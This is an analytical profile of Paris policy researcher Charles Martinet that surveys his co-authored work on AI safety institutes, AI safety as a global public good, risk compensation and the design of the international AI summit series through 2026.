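# Charles Martinet: career and work on international AI governance

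## Education and posts in Paris, Brussels and Oxford

Charles Martinet is a policy researcher in Paris who works on how governments can cooperate over the most capable AI systems. He is not the American actor of the same name who voiced Nintendo's Mario for decades. In June 2026 he was both head of policy at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit AI safety organisation in Paris, and a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the University of Oxford. His main publications, all written with others, are a 2025 paper on AI safety as a global public good, two memos on the future of the international AI summits, and a blueprint for mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together.

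The phrase "advanced AI" recurs in this work. The first summit memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), defines it as general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful systems "today". The definition is a little loose and sets no threshold for computing power or test scores. If "today" means January 2025, many cheap models now qualify. A footnote refers instead to the most powerful "available" systems, which can be read as a standard that rises as models improve. That reading is more useful for a summit series meant to last for years.

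A moving line requires someone in government who can tell what the newest models can do. That is the job of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries followed. Martinet's earlier writing on AI is largely about these institutes.

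### Sciences Po and the first jobs

Martinet studied at Sciences Po, the Paris Institute of Political Studies. He took a bachelor's degree in social sciences, covering philosophy, politics and economics, then a master's in international governance and diplomacy. The Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Charles Martinet*, lists both degrees and most of his early posts.

In Brussels he worked in the secretariat of the European Parliament's directorate-general for external policies, which supports the Parliament's committees on foreign affairs, trade and development. In Paris he worked in the economy ministry's international digital policy unit. A second biography, *Charles Martinet*, on the OECD's AI policy site, also lists the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. He also held two early-career fellowships, one with Talos,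 a programme that prepares people for careers in European AI policy, and a youth fellowship at the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, a yearly forum where officials, companies and campaigners debate how to run the internet.

Neither biography gives a year for any of this, and the two list the Parliament and the ministry in opposite orders, so the sequence can only be guessed. The only firm limit on the dates is that the Talos fellowship had ended by January 2025, according to the author notes in the summit memo.

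The biographies also don't explain why he moved into AI. His background in foreign affairs, digital policy, transatlantic relations and internet governance is closely related to the international politics of AI, so he could have moved into the field gradually, but this is an inference from a list of employers.

### GovAI and the Oxford initiative

His next step that can be roughly dated is a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that researches the opportunities and risks of AI and trains people to work on them. The fellowships last three months. In its *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, GovAI (2024) describes them as meant for people early in their careers and for established professionals new to the field. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, each fellow works independently on a topic they choose, with a primary mentor from the staff, research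 seminars and meetings to discuss unfinished work.

Martinet's biographies don't give the year or subject of his project. The summit memo's author notes describe him as a former "visiting fellow" at GovAI, so the project took place in summer 2024 at the latest. That summer is quite likely, though an earlier one is also possible.

The Oxford Martin School's out-of-date biography still lists Martinet as a current GovAI summer fellow, alongside his affiliation with AIGI. It was presumably written while he held both positions, which would mean his Oxford connection began no later than that summer. The two organisations are connected through Robert Trager, a political scientist who works on international relations and the regulation of frontier AI. He co-directs AIGI and is also international governance lead at GovAI, according to his AIGI page, *Robert Trager*.

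The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is part of the Oxford Martin School. Trager runs it with Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, and the initiative says its mix of technical and policy research sets it apart. Its international programme has three themes: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and preventing war. On its page *International AI Governance*, the initiative names two obstacles to international agreement. States compete, so each fears that a deal will leave it worse off than its rivals. They also differ in ideology, economic system and style of government, which makes common rules hard to write. All of Martinet's main papers belong to this programme.

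In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) listed Martinet as a research affiliate, a title that many people hold alongside a job elsewhere. His OECD biography also says he coordinates the initiative's international governance workstream. The June 2026 copy of that biography still listed both his Oxford and Paris roles, and his name is on an AIGI memo dated 15 July 2026. Whether he still held both titles at the end of that year is unconfirmed.

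### CeSIA and the red lines call

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI researcher and teacher, co-founded CeSIA in 2024 and directs it. CeSIA first focused on teaching. In its founding announcement, it said it wanted to spread a "culture of AI safety" in France and Europe, and cited the intensive ML4Good training courses and accredited classes at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. By 2026 its emphasis had moved to law. *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a CeSIA recruitment post from that spring, compares AI companies with banks before the financial crisis, when supervisors could inspect banks' accounts but could not compel changes. CeSIA aimed to spend the following 18 months building the capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, through defined risk thresholds, testing that does not depend on the companies' goodwill, compulsory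 disclosure and international coordination.

CeSIA is small for such a programme. In a CV, Segerie (2026) gives its staff as seven people, working on France, Europe and international agreements. A head of policy in a team that size is involved in nearly everything, so it is hard to separate Martinet's work from CeSIA's. The same spring, CeSIA advertised for a "Head of Policy Analysis" to lead its writing and publishing on AI policy, according to its *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*. That sounds close to Martinet's job, but applications closed on 22 May and his biography still listed him as head of policy in June, so the new post looks like an addition to his rather than a replacement.

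CeSIA also tries to show politicians that voters are on its side. It commissioned a survey from the polling firm OpinionWay and published the results in its newsletter as *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked to choose a priority, 62% picked "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% picked "performance and innovation". The results call for some caution because CeSIA campaigns for regulation and paid for the poll. The 62% is weaker evidence than the 8%, since the question about priorities put three attractive words in one option.

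The organisation's best-known project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, presented it at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people signed it, including 12 Nobel laureates. CeSIA counts 11 former heads of state among the signatories, while its director's CV gives 10. The CV lists Segerie as initiator and co-lead, and CeSIA says it started and coordinated the call. Neither account mentions Martinet. He may well have worked on the call as head of policy, but his role alone is not enough reason to list it among his achievements.

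### Writing on AI safety institutes

The Oxford Martin School biography lists four outlets that published Martinet's work (Euractiv, the German Marshall Fund, the Center for European Policy Analysis and the *European Studies Review*) but gives no titles, dates or subjects. An article he wrote with Alexandre Variengien, CeSIA's co-founder and head of research, gives a better view of his early work on AI. It appeared on the OECD's site on 29 July 2024.

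In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) argue for a public body for AI safety, partly because AI models are unpredictable. Nobody can say in advance how a model will respond to every new input or where its abilities stop, and people can extend those abilities after release by connecting the model to other tools. A test that is adequate this year may therefore be useless next year. Developers run their own tests but share no standard for them, and some tests touch on national security and require staff with security clearance. The public body would evaluate AI systems, carry out and fund basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

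Variengien and Martinet also discuss cooperation between institutes. Ten countries and the European Union had announced a network at the Seoul summit that May. The two suggest that the network's members could eventually divide testing by region or subject. Members could also agree on compatible thresholds of computing power, so that the same model triggers the same scrutiny in different countries, and help determine when a risk becomes intolerable.

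Institutes hesitate to share results because what a model can do is often a trade secret and sometimes a matter of national security. Their legal powers also differ. The EU's AI Office, which has a safety unit but is also a regulator, can demand information from companies and punish them, while institutes elsewhere often depend on what companies agree to show. Money is another obstacle, because public bodies have to compete with very rich companies for staff. The British institute had opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent.

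The last obstacle is the kind of access testers get. With "black-box" access they can only send a model questions and read its answers, while "white-box" access lets them examine its internal workings. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability if they see the model only after its final tuning, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still be capable of carrying them out.

*AI Safety Institutes* concludes that these obstacles are "surmountable", but its argument is uneven. It proposes secure channels to deal with secrecy, and lending experts and sharing tools to make up for thin budgets. It offers no remedy beyond effort and cooperation for the gap in legal powers or for companies that limit access. These problems persisted into spring 2026, when the American standards agency NIST was still signing agreements with individual companies to test their models before release, as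 CeSIA reported in the newsletter that carried its poll. CeSIA's later insistence on binding rules seems to address what the 2024 article left unresolved, although that position may not have come from Martinet.

Martinet is a less prominent co-author of two further papers on the subject. He is sixth of eight authors on Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, which grew out of a small expert workshop at AIGI. Participants proposed that institutes could evaluate models and develop standards, among other functions. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people share what was said but not who said it, so no idea in the paper can be traced to him. The paper's date is uncertain. The Oxford Martin School lists it as 12 July 2024 and AIGI's own page as 7 December 2024, probably because the date 12/7 was read in both British and American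 order.

The other paper, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), directly addresses the difference in legal powers. It compares the EU AI Office with the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and considers how closely the two should work on the functions they share, using four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. This approach is more careful than the general call for cooperation in 2024, because it allows that two institutes may do better to work separately on some tasks. Martinet is the last of the eight authors.

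### The EU code of practice

Martinet took part in the process that produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The code turns those duties into specific steps, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law. The final text was published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. By November 2025, most major providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025).

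Martinet participated as an "independent expert", a term the EU used both for the small group of chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the drafts and for some of the many outsiders who commented on them. He was not one of the chairs, so he was among the outsiders. According to the author notes in the summit memo, he was taking part in January 2025, during the drafting. Neither the notes nor his later biography lists the provisions he worked on.

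CeSIA makes bolder claims about its influence. Segerie reports contributing to all three rounds of the code and seeing recommendations enter the final draft word for word. This is the organisation's own account, and readers can't check it because it doesn't identify the passages. Martinet's share in the work is unknown. CeSIA has stayed involved through Segerie, who is part of a consortium that will evaluate the risk of harmful manipulation for the AI Office from 2026 to 2028. But the organisation is not confident that the rules will be enforced effectively. In its newsletter, it pointed to the European Commission's slow and weak penalties against digital platforms and doubted the Commission's willingness to stand up to the US government over AI.

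### Recurring collaborators

In Paris, Martinet regularly writes with his colleagues. He wrote with Variengien in 2024 and with Segerie on the 2025 blueprint. His main co-authors at Oxford are Trager and Lucia Velasco, an economist who advised Spanish ministers and prime ministers before moving into research. The first summit memo had 30 authors. The four primary authors were Velasco, Martinet, Trager and Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. The sequel, subtitled *One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), had 14 authors, and Martinet moved from second place to thirteenth.

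Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on modern machine learning, signed both memos and the blueprint. His name brings the papers attention that a young policy researcher could not attract alone. Ben Harack and Imane Bello are less famous but have been more regular signatories, signing all three of Martinet's main papers of 2025. Harack, a doctoral researcher at AIGI, studies how AI could trigger major wars and how states could check that others are keeping to an agreement. Bello is a lawyer who led work on the 2025 Paris summit for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

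## AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which appeared on 11 March 2025, is Martinet's most theoretical publication. It examines whether AI safety is a public good in the economic sense, like a stable climate, which benefits everyone but which nobody has enough reason to pay for alone. Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, of the Oxford China Policy Lab and AIGI, led the work. Martinet is seventh of the 16 authors, several of whom work at Chinese institutions.

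According to a note at the front, authorship "does not imply agreement with every point", and nothing shows which parts Martinet wrote. The paper makes no policy proposals. It ends with a long list of open research questions, including how to tell real safety progress from capability work labelled as safety, and whether calling AI safety a "global public good" makes governments more willing to cooperate.

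### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the scheme to Paul Samuelson's theory of public spending from 1954. Blomquist and colleagues illustrate it with international examples:

| | People can be excluded | People cannot be excluded |
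|---|---|---|
| **One user's benefit reduces another's** | Private goods: a cross-border oil reserve | Common goods: ocean fish stocks, Antarctic resources |
| **One user's benefit does not reduce another's** | Club goods: satellite networks, academic journals | Public goods: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, a low risk of world war |

Nobody can fence off the ocean, but when one fleet catches a fish, other fleets can't catch it. Any number of people can read the same journal article, although its publisher can put it behind a paywall.

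AI safety is a public good if the term means a world in which AI systems don't cause disasters. A country that spent nothing to prevent a disaster is as well protected as the one that paid. But a company that delays a model to make it safer bears the whole cost of the delay and receives only part of the benefit.

### Free riding and privileged groups

People can enjoy a public good without paying for it, which economists call free riding. Suppose a safety measure, such as a reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, costs 10 to provide and is worth 3 to each of ten states. Together the states would gain 30, so the measure is worth its cost, but a state that paid for it alone would end up 7 worse off.

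The ten states could split the bill, so that each pays 1 and gains 2 overall. But any state can drop out and still get its 3 for free, because the other nine would still gain by going ahead at about 1.1 each. All ten can reason this way, and once fewer than four are willing to pay, the measure costs each payer more than it brings.

If one state instead gains 12, perhaps because it has a large AI industry to protect, it will pay the whole 10 itself and still be 2 better off, while the other nine gain 27 in total without paying anything. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might provide some AI safety this way by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that powers acting separately may still race each other.

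A privileged group gets what its biggest member wants, which may be much less than the group needs. If another measure costs 10 but brings the large state only 8 and the others 3 each, no state would pay for it, even though the group would gain 35 in total.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Sharing the designs with its main Cold War enemy was worthwhile for the United States because it lowered the risk of accidental war. The early locks were also simple, so explaining them revealed little about the weapons.

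*Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* argues that AI developers won't necessarily be careful enough just because they would suffer from an AI disaster too. It compares them to a polluting company, which emits too much carbon even though its shareholders bear some of the harm from climate change.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about very small groups. It models two profit-seeking firms with no government over them. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the further the firms' capabilities run ahead of it, the higher the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but beyond a certain point they race, even though the danger is greater there. Faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all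 favour pausing.

Free riding also explains only part of why firms race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the harm a developer imposes on others from the developer's impatience and from the rewards of beating a rival. A fund that paid for everyone's safety research would leave the impatience and the rewards in place.

One remedy for free riding is to make everyone contribute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and also benefits their competitors. If the law required AI companies to buy cover from an insurer they jointly owned, they would in effect fund safety research together.

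### Earlier uses and the seven candidates

The idea predates 2025. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) called the safety of AI systems a public good and predicted that developers would free ride on each other's safety data, but noted that much depends on how safety affects consumers' choices. A developer whose customers pay more for a safe product has its own reason to invest in safety. A few months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) said in a footnote that AI safety "may be underfunded by default", in support of an international research project.

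The best-known statement came from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), those attending included Bengio and two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The participants' statement said that the global nature of the risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This use of the term is looser than the economists' definition, since a risk can cross borders without its remedy being a public good.

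Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the statement's recommendations in full. The scientists wanted states to set up an international body to ensure that each adopts minimum safeguards, including a register of models. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without human help. The scientists also called for independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development. This proposal addresses free riding most directly, though the statement did not settle who would pay how much.

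Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement with three other documents from 2024. A Chinese report released in Shanghai that July treats the ability to govern AI as the shared good. Its listed authors include a K. Jia and a J. Zhao, probably the Kai Jia and Jing Zhao who later co-wrote the public goods paper. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed, emphasises scientific understanding. A UN advisory body's report covers several goods at once, from knowledge to infrastructure. From these documents and a workshop in December 2024, the group compiled seven candidates:

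| Candidate | What everyone would share | Ways to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Safety assessments, emergency response |
| Scientific understanding | Knowledge of what AI can do and its risks | Research networks, open science |
| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Common standards, policy coordination |
| Development infrastructure | A fair chance to develop AI | Training, shared resources |
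| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Human oversight, protection of rights |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Shared tools and best practices |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Public-interest projects, benefit sharing |

Some items on the list fit the definition of a public good better than others. Technical safety fits well when it means freedom from AI disasters, and scientific knowledge fits once someone has published it. Development infrastructure fits badly because two researchers can't both use the same chip at full capacity, and its owner can refuse them both. The group's original table calls development resources "openly accessible", but that describes how people ought to run them. Elsewhere the paper acknowledges that computing power, research money and skilled staff are both rivalrous and excludable.

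Beneficial AI systems have a similar problem. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) points out that a language model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, yet its owner can restrict access. Blomquist and colleagues say the list of seven is meant to prompt discussion, and they do not choose among them. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a government would have to pick one to know what to fund.

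### Three difficulties and the lessons of older problems

A few companies and states build the most capable AI systems, so it is fairly clear who has to make them safe. One difficulty with making safety the whole world's responsibility is that the leading developers may find it easier to avoid their own.

Blomquist and colleagues look to nuclear safety for a way around this problem. After the Three Mile Island accident, the United States improved its own rules first, and these later contributed to international standards. National action of this kind makes clear who must do what. The comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that an accident prompted the reforms, since they also warn that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear once an advanced AI system is in use.

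Safety research can also make AI more capable. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can help people supervise AI but also build more powerful models. Incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. So Bucknall and colleagues, including Trager, Harack and Segerie but not Martinet, examined which kinds of work rivals could safely share. They rated common protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems as easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

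In their evaluation example, testers who want to find the upper limit of a model's abilities need techniques that bring out its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A state that shares its best testing methods with a rival may therefore help that rival build better AI.

The remaining difficulty is fairness. Safety rules could slow poorer countries' access to a technology they hope will help them develop, although they did little to create the danger. The same objection arose in climate talks, and the UN climate convention addressed it through "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not equal ones. An AI agreement could likewise place the heaviest obligations on the states that host frontier developers.

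Global health suggests that rich countries would have selfish reasons to help. An outbreak can start anywhere, so disease control depends on surveillance even in the places least able to afford it. Economists call this a "weakest link" problem. AI poses a similar problem because one careless developer can undo the precautions of the others. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model works only until someone else releases an equally capable system.

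Other kinds of safety depend on different efforts. Limiting ozone-destroying chemicals required the countries that made them and those that used them to act together. A breakthrough in proving that software is safe might need only one well-funded team. Blomquist and colleagues describe these possibilities but don't assign much of AI safety to any of them, so the comparison can't yet be used to decide where money should go.

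### Which parts of safety can be withheld

Many ways of making AI safe resemble club goods, because a company can keep a safety method secret or patent it. Testing tools can be restricted or shared. Britain's AI Security Institute released a testing platform called Inspect, a Singaporean foundation released one called Moonshot, and the international network of institutes used both in a joint exercise. Other countries benefit from these tools because their makers chose to share them.

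Access to models is the clearest case. Anthropic did not give the British institute early access to Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations did get early access. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had reversed the request by 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

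The European Union had waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency was not testing Mythos 5 until September, after a process that began in spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

These cases don't refute the public goods framing, because Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good itself from the tools that provide it. Nobody can restrict the benefits of a lower risk of global disaster to those who contribute. The distinction matters for policy because states can free ride on a safer world, while the owner of a model can demand something in return for access. The Venice scientists similarly proposed using exclusion, by letting countries make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards.

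### Risk compensation

The most serious published objection is that sharing safety research may not make the world safer. It comes from a model that Robert Trager, one of the paper's authors, had helped create by 2022. Companies may respond to a safer technology by taking more risk with it, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Competition makes this effect, called risk compensation, worse.

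Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how shared safety research can fail to make anyone safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system of a certain power carries a 10% risk of disaster and a shared breakthrough cuts this to 5%. A company could keep its system at the same power and benefit from the lower risk. It could also build a more powerful system that carries the old 10% risk, and it may well do so if it fears losing to a rival.

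Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that states can behave the same way, so making the riskiest technologies safer may achieve less than expected or even backfire when competitors are holding back from them. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible example from AI companies. Training models on human feedback made them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

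The best reply comes from the same model, in which companies can trade safety for performance only while more performance is within reach. If they are already building the most powerful systems they can, a safety improvement always lowers the risk. A large enough improvement also helps more cautious companies, because they eventually hit the same limit. In the model, shared research makes the world more dangerous only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice.

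This restores part of the case for sharing. But the limit on performance in AI keeps moving, and the model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps to move it. If it does, some of the safety benefit would still be lost as developers build more powerful systems. Paying for safety research solves the free-rider problem in research, but keeping the resulting safety also requires limits on the risks that competing developers may take.

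## How the AI summits should be organised

Governments that want to limit the risks AI developers take need somewhere to negotiate those limits. The closest thing they have is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In the memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco and colleagues argue that the series needs a firmer structure to keep producing results. The Oxford initiative's website dates it 3 February 2025, a week before the third summit opened in Paris.

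Martinet was a primary author of the memo, meaning he was among those who contributed most to its direction and content. It is unclear which recommendations he wrote or argued for, and authors did not have to agree with every one.

### What the first summits produced

Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley in November 2023, including China, the United States and the European Union. They signed the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing. The early summits also led to an international scientific report on AI safety.

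South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together in May 2024. Sixteen AI developers, from China as well as the West, promised that before the Paris summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks. After the deadline, a civil society group found that six companies had fully kept their commitments, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

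The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also came out of the Seoul summit. In early 2025 it connected the testing bodies of nine countries, including the United States and Kenya, with the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, and the memo warns that it might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network.

Meanwhile, the summits' agenda was growing. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay she wrote alone before the Paris meeting, points out that Bletchley dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusion. Paris had five workstreams, including the future of work, and safety was only part of one. Presidents and chief executives already attend the G7, the G20, Davos and several other AI meetings, so Velasco expects them to skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive. Those who do come can't follow five workstreams closely. The memo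 adds that Britain had experts in advanced AI to draw on, while later hosts may have fewer.

### The five choices

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosting** | Fixed rotation between countries; a vote among bidders; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Rotation between regions, with countries in each region bidding |
| **Secretariat** | The host's own team; a small team that stays on; an independent permanent body | A small team that stays on |
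| **Participants** | The host's choice; members who meet set criteria; core members plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one small and one broad |
| **Agenda** | The host's choice; parallel workstreams; a plan shared by three successive hosts; a steering committee | A plan shared by three successive hosts |
| **Frequency** | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

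Bidding tends to select hosts with enough money and commitment, but it also favours rich countries. Rotating the summits between regions is meant to correct for that. Members would choose each host two years ahead.

Setting up a secretariat is harder because the summits began before there was an institution to run them. Climate conferences have a treaty and a permanent office. The AI summits would have to build an office or borrow one from an existing organisation, and the obvious candidates raise problems of trust. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD. The memo recommends a small team that works with each host's staff and can grow later.

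The agenda proposal borrows from the European Union, where three successive presidencies jointly plan 18 months of work. Between summits, a core group would meet to review technical progress, discuss the latest scientific report and check whether participants had kept earlier promises.

It is not clear who would have final control over the agenda. Under the memo's proposal, a committee of member countries would control the advanced AI agenda, three hosts would plan together, and each host would keep final authority over what its own summit delivers. A host that disliked a topic could probably use that authority to sideline it.

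### Who would sit in each track

Members of Track 1 would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, the developers under their jurisdiction, their concentration of experts or their regulation. Members would review these criteria periodically. The memo's provisional list has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

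No African or Latin American country is on the Track 1 list, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part in the Bletchley summit. Only Track 1 countries could host, so the regional rotation would skip both regions until the list changed.

The leading AI companies would also attend Track 1, as observers if only countries can be members. Companies build the systems under discussion, and the Seoul commitments depended on them. Two of the people who wrote the memo worked at Google DeepMind, so they had some stake in whether companies get a seat.

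Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how advanced AI can serve the public, for example by speeding up scientific research. The host would set its agenda. The name is a little confusing because diplomats already use "track 2" for informal talks between academics and former officials, whereas both tracks in the memo involve governments.

### A small group or every country

A group of 16 can include both the United States and China and still be small enough to negotiate. Its members also have authority over most of the important AI companies. Any text that 193 countries all accept is likely to be weak, and the UN already offers a forum of that size.

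The main argument for universal membership is that a dangerous AI system could harm people in countries that had no part in building it or writing the rules for it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI, which leaves out many parts of the world. Having two tracks would make that gap official. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* objects to a different separation, between the governments that decide and the civil society groups and academics who advise, and calls for "mingled tracks" where they deliberate together.

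The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, first met in July 2026. The consultations for it give some idea of what a universal summit would discuss. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group consulted that ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

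That is a reason to discuss the safety of advanced AI separately, since most governments would probably spend their time on something else. But it also suggests that many of them would consider Track 2 the more important half of the summit, while the memo proposes concentrating political declarations on Track 1.

### Advanced AI or a broad agenda

The memo admits that its focus on advanced AI may create "artificial divisions" within AI governance. This is a good objection, because criminals can make a convincing fake video with a cheap, older model, and a government deciding how to regulate AI has to weigh benefits and dangers together. Velasco's essay accepts that a broad agenda can help people see how the issues connect.

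The memo's answer is that advanced AI poses unique challenges and that countries need to keep their different rules coherent. The second reason applies equally to ordinary AI. Velasco's argument about attention is stronger, because leaders have perhaps a day or two for a summit and other forums already cover AI in general.

### Freedom for hosts or a permanent structure

Heads of government put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, so a fixed agenda and a strong secretariat would give them less reason to do so. The memo acknowledges this concern and says sustained political will matters more than any particular design.

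The Seoul commitments illustrate the problem with leaving everything to hosts. A permanent team could have tracked the companies' progress and warned governments before the deadline that some were behind. It could not have forced any company to comply, but outsiders would not have had to count afterwards how many had complied.

After the Paris summit, Henry de Zoete, another of the memo's primary authors, called for summits every six months, more often than the memo recommends. He accepted that some might be smaller or partly online, but companies were releasing new models every quarter. "We can't wait 12 months," he said in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). The memo discusses a six-month schedule but warns that this could strain hosts, exclude countries with small budgets and leave too little time to carry out the previous summit's promises. An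 interim meeting would partly satisfy his demand, though ministers and experts would attend rather than national leaders.

### Paris and Delhi

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United Kingdom, which had started the series, and the United States did not sign its declaration. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the meeting turned to "boosterism" and revealed deep fractures in AI governance.

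The Paris summit supports the memo's warning about losing focus, but two tracks might not have helped. The United States objected that regulation could slow innovation, and it would probably have raised the same objection in a smaller meeting.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 was far larger, with 300,000 attendees according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 92 signatories to the declaration, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The organisers had delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Although the United States signed, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his country would "totally reject global governance of AI".

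Brookings suggests that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal institutions. If so, it is more likely to accept the memo's informal style of summit than a treaty, but it could be reluctant to accept a strong secretariat.

### How the recommendations have fared

**Hosting** has come closest to the memo's plan. At Delhi, Switzerland confirmed that it would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026), which gives the Emirates about two years' notice or more. The hosts have also alternated between Europe and Asia since the first summit. But Switzerland volunteered, and there is no sign that members voted on competing bids. Switzerland is also not on the memo's provisional Track 1 list, so it could not have hosted under the memo's rules.

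The summit hosts cooperate to some extent on the agenda. The Emirates, the 2028 host, will co-chair the 2027 Swiss summit, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India, the previous host, held an official preparatory event with Switzerland in Bengaluru, which Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) covered in early December. But the Swiss government set the strategic direction itself, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, none of which is specific to advanced AI.

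The host is still responsible for the **secretariat**. Swiss ministries are preparing the Geneva summit under Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN. Swiss officials have said they want more continuity between summits, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, but they did not mention a team that would stay on afterwards when they announced the arrangements for Geneva.

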